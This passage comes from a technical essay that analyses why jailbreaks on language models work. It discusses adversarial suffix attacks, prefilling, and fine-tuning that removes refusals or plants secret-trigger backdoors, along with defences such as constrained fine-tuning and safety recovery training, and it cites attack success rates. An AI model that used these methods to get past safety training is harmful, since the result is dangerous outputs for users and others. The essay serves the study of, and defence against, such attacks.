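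L(s) = −log P(y*₁, … y*ₘ | x, s)

Here m is the number of tokens in the opening. A lower value means the model is more likely to begin its answer with exactly those tokens. The formula does not include anything after them. In the earlier two-factor example, the search raises P(start) and relies on the model for P(continue).

Zou's team did not target a complete harmful answer, because a request can have many harmful answers and the one the attacker writes may not be the one the model is most likely to produce. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many. Targeting a single agreeable token such as "Sure" was not enough, because a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that token likely. So the target opening repeats the request. They expected a model that had produced this opening to continue with the harmful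 content, a tendency Lyu and colleagues later called autoregressive consistency.

The attack often worked on models from 2023. It made the open-weight model Vicuna behave harmfully on 99 of 100 requests. Suffixes found on open models succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude. Success rates also vary widely among later models. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) built each suffix for a single request and tested it on many others. The average suffix worked on 35% of requests with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2% with Llama-3.1-8B, both models from 2024.

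Qi and colleagues write that objectives of this kind "work by exactly exploiting shallow safety alignment". This explains well why attackers can succeed by targeting only the opening of an answer. If safety training had also made the rest of a harmful answer improbable, a likely opening would gain them little. But the formula describes only how the attacker selects a suffix. The selected suffix may also have other effects inside the model, because a search that scores only the opening doesn't rule them out.

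### A test to separate objective from mechanism

In a prefilling attack, the opening is all that the attacker adds. A suffix stays in the prompt, so it appears in every factor of the answer's probability:

P(y | x, s) = P(y₁ | x, s) × P(y₂ | x, s, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, s, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)

This matters most for a deeply aligned model. In the earlier two-factor example, a suffix that changed only the deep model's P(start) led to harm 2.5% of the time. If the suffix also raised P(continue) from 0.05 to 0.5, the figure would be 25%, and the deeper alignment would lose much of its value.

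Removing the suffix partway through an answer would separate its effect on the first few tokens from its effect on later ones. The researcher lets the model start answering a harmful request with the suffix in place, cuts the answer after its first few tokens, deletes the suffix, and lets the model continue from there. If harmful answers remain about as common as before, the opening is enough to keep the model answering. If the model now refuses, the suffix was also acting on later tokens.

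| Added to the request | Fixed opening | What the rate of harm would show |
|---|---|---|
| Working suffix | The affirmative opening it produced | Effect of suffix and opening together |
| Nothing | The same opening | Effect of the opening alone |
| Random string of equal length | The same opening | Whether extra text matters in itself |
| Working suffix | The start of a refusal | Effect of the suffix without its opening |

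The model should write new continuations in all four conditions, because some attacks that succeeded once would fail if the response were sampled again. The cut also has to come early, because after 50 tokens the model may have a good deal of harmful text in its context, and the prefilling experiments show that models often continue a harmful answer from such text without any suffix.

*Beyond the Opening* (2026) uses a similar design to study how long models reason. It replaces the first token of a model's written reasoning, keeps the tokens after it fixed up to lengths between 50 and 200 tokens, and measures how much more the model writes. The same method would suit a study of refusals that varies the suffix instead of the first token.

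### Before the first answer token

A chat model's prompt ends with turn markers that signal the start of its answer. The model computes the first token of its answer from its internal state at the last marker, so a suffix can change that token only by changing the state.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) measured this change along the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activation space that influences whether the model refuses. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen-1.8B-Chat refused and ran each alone, with a working adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the answer, activation along the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random string. With the working suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

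They then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Normally these eight attended to the harmful request, but when the suffix was added they attended to it instead, and their contribution to refusal dropped sharply.

This gives the early-token account a plausible mechanism, in which a refusal opening becomes unlikely because the heads that would trigger it attend to the wrong part of the prompt. But the study covers only one small model and one suffix, and its measurements stop where the answer begins, so they can't show how a suffix affects tokens later in the answer. Arditi and colleagues also mention earlier work that found suffixes hardly change a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings could both be right if the model still represents the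 harm but its refusal signal weakens. *HARC* (2026) does find that harmfulness and refusal are separate directions, though it studies other jailbreaks.

The link between suppression and success also holds in a much larger experiment. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tried each suffix on requests it wasn't built for, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. They measured how far each suffix pushed the model's state away from the refusal direction, again before the answer began. A push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 4 in Llama-3.2-1B and about 35 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with Qwen2.5-3B and Vicuna-13B in between.

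When they added other features to the analysis, the push away from refusal remained the best predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own activation of the refusal direction mattered more. They also changed the search to reward the push directly. In Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and giving the push too much weight lowered it to about 1%. Moving the model away from refusal therefore helps an attack but isn't enough alone.

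*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar pattern with jailbreak prompts from a synthetic dataset. Internal features linked to refusal weakened substantially when a jailbreak succeeded but changed little when the model refused, and most of the difference arose at the final turn markers. Suppression can also be partial. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) examined a model with several refusal directions and found that prompt-based jailbreaks weakened five of them by 10% to 58%.

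### How a suffix takes over attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the shift in attention more precisely, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. At each layer, attention adds a vector to the model's state at the last turn marker. This vector is the sum of contributions from every part of the prompt. They scored each part as

dominance = (contribution · total) / ‖total‖²

so that all the scores add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), and their scores are 0.75 and 0.25.

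GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high on dominance as other added texts of similar length, including handwritten instructions to agree. In successful attacks, they also heavily suppressed the request's contribution. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes. The pattern also held among attempts that the model refused, so high dominance wasn't just a by-product of success.

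The team also weakened the attack by reducing the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's message to the turn markers to a tenth of their strength. On prompts chosen so that 60% of the attacks worked, the success rate fell to 9% in Gemma-2-2B, 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general tests fell by at most about two points.

An adversarial string seems to work differently when it isn't a suffix. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) searched for strings to put in front of the request. On 100 AdvBench requests, these strings succeeded slightly less often than suffixes with Llama-2-7B-Chat (35% against 40%) and more often with Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%). But when these strings succeeded, attention from the affirmative opening still went mainly to the request in most layers.

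The difference probably arises because these models process text from left to right. A string placed before the request can change how the model represents the request itself, whereas a suffix can only compete with the request for attention later on. Taking over attention is therefore one way to prevent a refusal, but it doesn't explain adversarial strings in general. This isn't evidence against the early-token account, because the search was optimized for the same affirmative opening in both positions.

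### After the opening

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the removal test. They supplied Gemma-2-2B with an affirmative opening, as in a prefilling attack, and compared prompts that ended in a GCG suffix with prompts that ended in a meaningless string. Most of the suffixes made the attack more successful. The opening was the same in both cases, so the suffixes must have changed what came after it.

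They also took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the later text. Blocking it at the turn markers made nearly every attack fail, while blocking it at the affirmative opening only occasionally stopped an attack. To test whether the attacks failed just because the model no longer wrote an agreeable opening, they forced the answer to begin with "Sure" with the markers still blocked, and nearly every attack still failed. When they supplied a full affirmative opening, blocking attention at the markers stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

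This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the early-token account, in which a suffix matters only because of the opening it produces. If that were true, supplying the opening should have rescued nearly all the attacks. The result is weaker evidence against Qi and colleagues' broader claim, because these openings only agreed to the request, whereas the original prefilling experiment gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first words of an actual harmful answer. Openings of that kind might have rescued more attacks.

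Another of the team's experiments shows how the effect could last. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request, then copied the attention outputs at the turn markers from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases the model then gave a harmful answer, even though the suffix in its prompt was one that had failed. Copying the outputs for the first few answer tokens as well worked slightly better. The model can therefore continue a harmful answer without attending to the working suffix. It can probably attend to the turn markers instead, which remain in the context throughout the answer and keep the state that the suffix created there.

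Ben-Tov and colleagues also call this mechanism shallow, but they mean that it is concentrated in the few tokens just *before* the answer, whereas Qi and colleagues mean the first few tokens *of* the answer. The two ideas are compatible. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that inserting new turn markers after hundreds of harmful tokens often made a model refuse. In both studies, whether a model refuses depends heavily on its state at the turn markers. The removal test would delete the suffix and let the model recompute that state, which would probably stop many of the harmful answers.

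Prefilling works partly through the model's attention to the harmful opening, while a suffix works largely through the markers before the answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) blocked early attention from the answer back to the prefilled text, which raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% for a matched control. The early-token account groups the two attacks together, but they interfere with the model in different places.

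Other jailbreak prompts give mixed evidence on how much the opening of a model's answer determines the rest. According to *HARC*, two kinds of jailbreak suppressed the signals for harm and refusal before the answer began. Both signals recovered strongly during the answer, but too late to redirect it. This is the expected result if the model has learned to refuse only at the start.

*JailbreakLens* (2024) describes a contrary case in which a model began with an ordinary refusal to an optimised jailbreak prompt, then gave the harmful instructions anyway. Qi and colleagues saw no such reversals when they supplied refusal openings to aligned models without an adversarial prompt. One example proves little about suffixes, but it shows that text in the prompt can still affect the response after a safe opening. The last condition of the removal test would measure this effect.

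### Agreement without a harmful answer

A suffix can produce the opening it was optimized for and still fail as an attack. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that very long suffixes often led models to answer an unrelated request, even when the search had made "Sure" the first token. Ben-Tov and colleagues treat answers that agree and then refuse as a separate group of failures.

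Safety training isn't needed to explain an unrelated answer, since the suffix has displaced the request. An answer that agrees and then refuses is more informative because it shows that the model can recover from a bad opening. Its P(continue) is below 1, so some of its safety training must affect more than the first tokens.

The unrelated answers also raise the question of how the model can still answer the request when the attention results show a suffix suppressing it so strongly. The suppression happens at the turn markers, where the model appears to decide whether to refuse. The answer tokens can still attend to the request directly, and the target opening repeats it. A successful suffix probably has to weaken the request's influence on whether the model refuses without erasing the topic.

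*AdvPrefix* (2024) criticises the standard objective as misspecified and overconstrained, and reports considerably more effective attacks when the search targets more carefully chosen openings. This supports the early-token account, since changing only the target opening improved the attacks. But it also means that P(continue) depends on the opening as well as the model, because some agreeable openings lead to a full harmful answer much more often than others.

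### Objectives that don't target an opening

Some suffix searches have other targets. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) generates suffixes that bypass refusal directions inside the model. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) scores the text of a harmful answer and the probability that the model starts to refuse. This broader objective still measures refusal at the first generated token, on the grounds that refusal is already decided there. In 2023, Zou and colleagues also made Vicuna reproduce an exact target string in 88 of 100 cases, so attackers were never limited to eliciting a short opening.

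Suffix attacks can therefore work without targeting an affirmative opening, although it is a convenient target. This weakens the idea that they succeed because of this particular objective. It is much weaker evidence about whether safety training is concentrated at the opening, because a suffix that suppresses refusal internally will usually prevent a refusal opening as well. Searching for a suffix that produces an affirmative opening also seems to find ones that suppress refusal internally. The suffixes that Ball and colleagues studied came from this ordinary search, and the successful ones tended to push the model away from the refusal direction. The removal test could show whether suffixes from the two kinds of search differ in how much they affect later tokens.

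### How far the explanation fits

Shallow alignment appears to be a main reason why the simple objective of a suffix attack works. The search can target just the first few tokens of the answer because the model will usually supply the rest. Qi and colleagues report that extending safety training deeper into the answer made their model more resistant to suffixes.

Shallow alignment explains less completely how a finished suffix works. The suffix changes the model's state before the first answer token, and that change keeps helping the attack even when the answer's opening is already in place. The suffix works partly because alignment is shallow in the output, and partly because a string in the prompt can easily suppress the refusal signal.

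The account fits better if the critical point is a few tokens earlier. Safety training seems to teach a model to decide whether to refuse as its turn begins, and the opening tokens express that decision. A suffix interferes with the decision, whereas a prefilled opening overrides the tokens that would express it. This is still a hypothesis about fairly small models, since Arditi's, Ball's and Ben-Tov's teams all ran their suffix experiments on chat models with at most 13 billion parameters. If it holds more widely, training a model to recover from harmful openings will protect it against a suffix only to the extent that the suffix doesn't also suppress the recovery.

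## Harmful and benign fine-tuning

A suffix weakens a model's refusals only while it is in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so afterwards the model may answer a plainly worded harmful request. Qi and colleagues also attribute this attack to shallow alignment. If refusals depend on the opening tokens of a response, an attacker only has to change the model's predictions for those tokens, which could explain why so little training is enough to remove refusals.

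### The first six training steps

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They measured the training loss and the size of its gradient at each position in those answers. They also had the fine-tuned model answer the HEx-PHI requests and measured how far its predictions at each position in its answers diverged from the original aligned model's.

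The loss, the gradient and the KL divergence were all much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The attack raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The aligned model gives a harmful opening a very low probability, so the loss and gradient start high on those tokens. Given a harmful opening, a shallowly aligned model already predicts the rest of the harmful answer fairly well, so the loss and gradient start lower on later tokens. One would expect these curves if safety training had changed mainly the opening tokens.

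### What the largest change leaves open

Fine-tuning changed the opening tokens most, but smaller changes later in the answer could matter too. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful start from 1% to 90%, which gives a KL divergence of about 3.8 at that position. Suppose it also lowers the model's chance of abandoning a harmful answer from 0.2% to 0.02% at each token. The divergence at each later position is only about 0.001, too small to notice on the same graph, but the model would now complete 94% of the 300-token harmful answers it starts, up from 55%.

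Training on the opening tokens could also alter later predictions indirectly, because all positions share the same weights.

The success rates suggest that fine-tuning also changed the model's behavior after the opening. Prefilling 40 harmful tokens made the same model answer only 57.0% of the same requests harmfully. If fine-tuning only made a harmful opening certain, it should succeed about as often as prefilling, but it reached 87.9% in six steps. Llama-2's system prompt can't explain the gap, because Qi and colleagues left it out of the prefilling test. The fine-tuned model may have lost whatever weak safety it still had later in an answer. It may also have learned from the training examples to write fuller and more specific answers, which earn the judge's top score more often.

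Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of Course I Can!*, offer a more direct measurement. They fine-tuned the 2024 model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful data and on two harmless-looking datasets used in other attacks. They then started each of the model's answers with either a refusal or an agreeable opening, and counted how often the rest was harmful.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a supplied refusal | Harmful after a supplied agreeable opening |
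|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87% |
| After harmful data | 3.7% | 78% | 97.3% |
| After harmless-looking data, set 1 | 13% | 3% | 86.3% |
| After harmless-looking data, set 2 | 17.3% | 5% | 87.3% |

As the early-token account predicts, fine-tuning on the two harmless-looking sets made refusal openings rare but barely changed the model's behaviour after either kind of opening. Harmful data also made refusal openings rare, but supplying one no longer protected the model, which went on to give a harmful answer 78% of the time.

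Kazdan and colleagues used 5,000 training examples, 50 times as many as Qi and colleagues, so the damage after the opening may have been smaller in the original study. But training on openly harmful data can clearly change more than the opening of a response.

Kazdan and colleagues tested a defence in which the original aligned model generates the first 15 tokens of each answer and the fine-tuned model generates the rest. On Llama and Gemma models, this reduced the success rate of attacks that used harmless-looking data from 37–73% to 10–17%, because those attacks depended mostly on the opening of the answer.

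### A training objective that protects the opening

Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by changing how fine-tuning works. If the attack succeeds by changing the opening tokens, a training method that holds those tokens in place should stop it. For each token of a training answer, let rₜ be the probability that the model in training gives it, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gives it:

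rₜ = P_trained(yₜ | x, y₁, … yₜ₋₁) / P_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁, … yₜ₋₁)

The constrained objective minimises, averaged over the training examples,

−Σ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log rₜ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. Differentiating this gives the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning, except that each token's share has an extra weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

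At the start of training, the model being fine-tuned is identical to the aligned model, so rₜ and wₜ are both 1 and the method behaves like ordinary fine-tuning. As a training token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model, its weight wₜ falls. The table shows how much of the ordinary fine-tuning gradient remains.

| Token's probability compared with the aligned model | βₜ = 0.1 | βₜ = 0.5 | βₜ = 2 |
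|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times higher | 89% | 48% | 2% |
| 100 times higher | 77% | 18% | 0.02% |

When βₜ is small, the weight stays near 1 and the objective is almost the ordinary loss plus a constant. When βₜ is large, the weight drops towards 0 as soon as the token becomes more probable than it was before fine-tuning, and rises towards 2 if the token becomes less probable. Training then mainly stops the token's probability from falling. The same loss can be derived from a reinforcement learning objective with a separate KL penalty at each position, weighted by βₜ.

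Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for all later ones. Constraining the first token less than the next four leaves some room for tasks whose answers begin unusually.

With this objective, the rate of harmful answers after training on the 100 harmful examples fell from 88.9% to 4.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. For an "identity-shifting" attack, which trains the model to adopt a wholly obedient persona, the rate fell from 79.5% to 8.1% for Llama-2 and from 83.6% to 9.1% for Gemma. A third attack trains the model to give harmful answers only when the request contains a secret trigger. With the trigger present, the objective cut Llama-2's rate from 90.9% to 10.9%.

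Qi and colleagues also trained the models on three ordinary tasks to test whether they could still learn under the constraint. With the constraint, Llama-2 scored 50.1 on summarising conversations and 98.5 on writing database queries, compared with 51.7 and 99.1 without it. It solved 37.4% of a set of school maths problems with the constraint and 41.7% without it. It had solved 25.5% before any fine-tuning, so the constraint reduced its improvement in maths by about a quarter. Gemma's three scores stayed within a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning.

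The harmful-answer rates come from tests with plain requests, which the constrained models usually refused from the first word, so the rates don't measure how the models would have continued a harmful answer. With βₜ at 0.1, most of the training signal still reaches the later tokens, so training on harmful examples may have made the models better at continuing harmful text. Starting a constrained model's answers with harmful text would test this.

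It is also unclear how long such protection lasts. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the harmful-answer rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from nearly zero to nearly 100% under ordinary training on harmful data. Four safety-aware methods delayed the rise considerably, but none prevented it as training continued.

### Is it really the opening that matters?

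Qi and colleagues also ran the constrained method on Llama-2 with the same βₜ at every position.

| βₜ | Harmful answers after harmful examples | Harmful answers after identity shifting | Summarisation score | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 86.2% | 41.6% | 51.7 | 39.4% |
| 0.5 throughout | 7.2% | 17.1% | 49.8 | 34.8% |
| 2 throughout | 0.5% | 3.4% | 42.5 | 2.1% |
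| 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 4.6% | 8.1% | 50.1 | 37.4% |

The top and bottom rows differ only in the constraint on the first five tokens. Strengthening that constraint cut harmful answers from 86.2% to 4.6%, which is good evidence that protecting these tokens is enough to keep the model refusing plain requests after this attack.

The main experiment doesn't show that protection works only at the opening. A moderate constraint of 0.5 on every token gave an attack success rate of 7.2%, nearly as low as the 4.6% from concentrating the constraint on the opening. But the uniform constraint also covers the opening, so this result can't show whether constraining later tokens would be enough. Testing that would require the reverse of the main experiment, which is missing, with a weak constraint on the first five tokens and a strong one on the rest. If the early-token account is right, the attack should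 still succeed in that setting.

Usefulness is the stronger reason to concentrate the constraint on the opening. The strongest constraint gave the safest model, but that model solved only 2.1% of the maths problems, compared with 25.5% before fine-tuning. The constraint therefore removed most of the model's existing maths ability, as well as preventing it from learning.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, that a KL penalty of equal strength on every token was either too weak to preserve safety or too strong for the model to learn its task. They selected particular tokens rather than positions, choosing those that an aligned model favours more than its base model does in safe answers to harmful requests. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "but". Making 50 such tokens more likely throughout the answer cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from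 33.5% to 0.5%, while the rate with random tokens was 35.0%.

Most of those ten tokens would fit naturally into the first sentence of a refusal, so this result partly agrees with the early-token account, although the method protects the tokens wherever they occur. Blocking the 50 tokens altogether raised harmful answers only to 41.5%, which suggests that the model could often avoid a harmful answer without them.

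Their work also points to a limit on protecting later tokens. When a training example is harmful, the aligned model used as the reference also receives the harmful text as input, which can make it less likely to refuse. Keeping the trained model close to this reference preserves little safety if the reference would also continue the harmful answer. The team therefore adds a second set of predictions, which the reference model makes without the request as input.

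### The effect of a slow start

The constrained method is weak at the beginning of training because every weight starts at 1, which makes the first steps the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Six ordinary steps were enough to remove most of Llama-2's refusals. Qi and colleagues therefore gradually raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, over the first ten steps to give the constraint time to take effect.

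The main comparison used warm-up for the constrained method but not for ordinary fine-tuning. A further experiment with Llama-2 separates the effect of warm-up from that of the constraint. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Training data | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
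| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Secret trigger, present in the request | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

For harmful examples, warm-up alone did not help. The constraint produced most of the improvement, but without warm-up it left 29.1% of answers harmful. For identity shifting, the constraint alone helped less than warm-up alone, and only the combination worked well. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the safety improvement comes from the constraint, which is true for two of the three attacks but not for identity shifting.

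For summarisation, warm-up alone cut harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint alone left them at 23.1%. The constrained method's apparent success on this task therefore came almost entirely from warm-up. For database queries, either change was enough by itself.

Warm-up reduces the early changes at every token position, not just the opening ones, so we can't tell from its success which tokens were responsible for the damage. But the damage was avoidable without making the model worse at the task, since the summarisation score was 51.9 with warm-up and 51.7 without.

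### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Conversation summaries and database queries contain nothing that teaches a model to help with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on them weakens safety because of a difference in style. Task data usually begins with the answer itself, without the "Sure" that instruction tuning has made likely. The model therefore gives the first few tokens a low probability, so they produce large gradients, as the first tokens of harmful answers do.

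Those gradients are meant to change how the model opens its answers to harmless requests. But the model uses the same weights when it opens a refusal, and a large, abrupt change may spill over. Qi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their best evidence is the timing. After ten steps of training on summaries, harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 22.1%. After more than 600 steps they had reached only 25.5%. With database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. So between 86% and 90% of the damage came in the first ten steps. (Their main comparison, an average of three runs, gives final figures of 23.4% and 15.4%.)

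The timing fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the model may change quickly at all positions early in training on a new kind of data. A better test would be to leave the first few tokens of each training answer out of the loss. If the model then kept refusing harmful requests without warm-up, training on those tokens would be responsible for the usual drop in refusals.

Ordinary training did little damage to Gemma's safety. It gave harmful answers to at most 2.9% of requests after training on any of the three tasks, compared with 1.8% before. This may be partly because Qi and colleagues trained it at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama-2. *DataRx* (2026) also treats the learning rate as important, but reports that a weakly aligned Mistral model lost much of its safety even at a conservative rate. Higher rates generally gave better results on the task, so developers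 may have a reason to accept the risk.

Research on individual training examples gives the style explanation some support. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) looks for harmless-looking examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of unsafe behaviour. It identifies direct responses as one possible source of damage, as Qi and colleagues' explanation would suggest. But it also lists examples in which a software tool fails, which have no obvious connection to a missing "Sure".

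*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a change of style is enough to weaken refusals. In its experiments with three aligned models, harmless data weakened refusals when it moved the model from refusing towards answering, but not when a narrow surface change was enough to fit the data. Dropping a polite phrase sounds like such a change. The two findings may describe different ways that fine-tuning weakens refusals, since models don't normally refuse to summarise a conversation. Still, if a model can learn a new opening without losing its refusals, a large gradient at the first few tokens can't be the whole explanation.

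The damage can also be far greater than Qi and colleagues found. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. The models had given almost no harmful answers before fine-tuning, but afterwards attack success on HEx-PHI rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Their starting models had been through supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and may have been less robust than Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had repeatedly trained on safety data.

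Guo and colleagues also tested a common explanation called gradient conflict, which holds that a few unusual examples damage safety because their gradients oppose safety training. Fine-tuning on the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, or a random selection did similar damage. Guo and colleagues accept that conflict can be enough to cause the damage but reject the claim that it is necessary. The result is compatible with Qi and colleagues' hypothesis, because almost any example, whatever its content, can have an opening to which the model assigns low probability.

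One of their results directly supports the early-token account. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal at the position where the model writes its first answer token still grew through the later layers. But a compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger, so the model no longer began its answer with a refusal, as it had before fine-tuning.

Supplying a fixed refusal opening, without changing the weights, cut attack success by 50%. This is a large effect, but smaller than the shallow-alignment account suggests, because if fine-tuning had damaged only the opening, restoring it should have restored most of the safety. Even the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, had a harmful-answer rate about three quarters lower after the words "I cannot". Some of the damage in the fine-tuned models was probably further into the answer, as it was when Kazdan and colleagues trained on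 harmful data.

### The safety basin

Fine-tuning may also break refusals for reasons unrelated to token positions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists the early-token account alongside several others, which attribute the loss of refusals to changes in a sparse set of weights, similarity between fine-tuning data and safety data, or a move out of a "safe basin".

The basin comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They treated a model's weights θ as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, moved it in a random direction d, and measured safety S at each distance α:

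f(α) = S(θ + αd)

Peng and colleagues scaled the direction so that the change in each layer was proportional to the size of that layer's weights. As the weights moved along this direction, four open-weight chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, stayed about as safe as before for some distance, then abruptly lost their safety. Their general knowledge scores declined gradually. The paper calls the region where safety holds the safety basin.

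On this account, fine-tuning is dangerous because it moves the weights out of the basin. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, each pass over the data took the model further from its starting point, until it left the basin. The attack succeeded on 95.4% of 520 AdvBench requests. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the model stayed inside the basin and the attack success rate stayed close to zero.

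Unlike the early-token account, this one covers any training that moves the weights too far in a bad direction, whether or not the opening tokens have the largest gradients. It also gives a simple reason why warm-up protects refusals, since smaller first steps are less likely to move the weights that far.

It explains less convincingly why so few steps are enough. Random changes had to be quite large before they broke the models, whereas six steps of fine-tuning presumably move the weights only a short distance. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one that fine-tuning takes. A model can therefore withstand large random changes but break after a small change in the fine-tuning direction. Large gradients at the opening tokens could plausibly explain why fine-tuning moves the weights in that direction so quickly.

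The abrupt edge of the basin might come from the opening of the answer. Peng and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no refusal phrase. Suppose the first token is either "I" or "Sure". As the weights move, the probability of "I" can fall from 0.9 to 0.51 without changing the answer. At 0.49, the model begins with "Sure" every time. A gradual change in the first token's probability would then look like an abrupt edge, especially if many requests crossed the halfway point at about the same distance. Peng and colleagues also found the basin with other measures and other sets of requests, so checking for refusal phrases didn't create it alone. But sampling answers at an ordinary temperature, or plotting the probability of a refusal opening, would show how much of the abruptness comes from always choosing the most likely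 token.

The main experiments don't distinguish between the two accounts. Adding safe examples keeps the weights inside the basin, but it also trains the model to keep opening with refusals. The constrained objective protects the opening tokens, but those tokens produce the largest gradients, so constraining them probably also reduces how far the weights move overall. A fair test would compare two fine-tuned models whose weights had moved equally far, one constrained on its opening tokens and the other on its later tokens. The basin account by itself gives no reason to expect a difference, while the early-token account predicts that only the first model would keep refusing.

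Both accounts could be true. One describes where in the answer the training signal is strongest, and the other describes how much the weights can change before refusals fail. Large gradients at the start of the answer could push the model out of the basin.

### When the opening refusal survives

Kazdan and colleagues showed in 2025 that some fine-tuning attacks can succeed without removing the refusal from the model's first few tokens. An aligned model that has started to refuse almost never goes on to give a harmful answer, so these attacks must change what the model does after it starts to refuse.

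Shallow alignment has some bearing on fine-tuning attacks that leave the opening of a refusal intact. If safety training has done little to the later tokens, it has also done little to stop an attacker from changing them. But the habit of finishing a refusal comes from pre-training, so an attack that breaks it damages something safety training relied on but didn't teach. The early-token account can explain why the opening was the only safeguard, but not how an attack gets around it while it is still in place.

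The constrained objective keeps the first five tokens close to the aligned model's predictions and leaves the rest almost free, so it offers little protection when the attacker changes later tokens instead. Having the aligned model write the first 15 tokens also offers little protection, since a refusal in those tokens no longer guarantees a safe answer. The damage is also harder to measure, because a search for refusal phrases would count harmful answers that open with a refusal as safe, and so might a developer who reads only their first lines.

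A company that offers fine-tuning therefore has to check the finished model's complete answers as well as the customer's data. It can do this because it still runs the model after training. It can also impose its own training objective, whereas an attacker with open weights chooses the loss and can leave the constraint out.

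## Whether deeper alignment stops all four attacks

Constraining the opening tokens during fine-tuning protects a refusal but does not stop a harmful answer that has already begun. Qi and colleagues also trained the model in advance to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. This is the main causal test of their explanation. If all four attacks succeed because safety training barely affects the later tokens, then training those tokens should weaken all four.

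### Training a model to turn back

Each safety recovery example combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a complete refusal r. In the paper's illustration, the harmful answer breaks off during the first step of its instructions, and a stock refusal follows. Ordinary safety training data contains almost no text like this.

The training minimises the average of

α × [−log P(r | x, h₁, … hₖ)] + (1 − α) × [−log P(y′ | x′)]

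The first term makes the refusal more probable after the harmful opening. The harmful tokens are only context, so the model doesn't learn to write them. Next-token probabilities add up to one, so making a refusal more likely at that point leaves less probability for continuing the harmful answer. The second term trains the model to give ordinary answers y′ to harmless requests x′, and α is 0.2.

Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, none of which appeared in their tests. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy that no longer refused after fine-tuning wrote the harmful answers. Half the time they set k to zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise picked k at random from 1 to 100. For the harmless requests they used the original model's own answers, to preserve its normal behaviour. They made ten passes over the 256 requests, or about 160 training steps. Because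 they had no access to Meta's alignment data, they added this training to the finished chat model instead of building it in from the start, which they acknowledge is not ideal.

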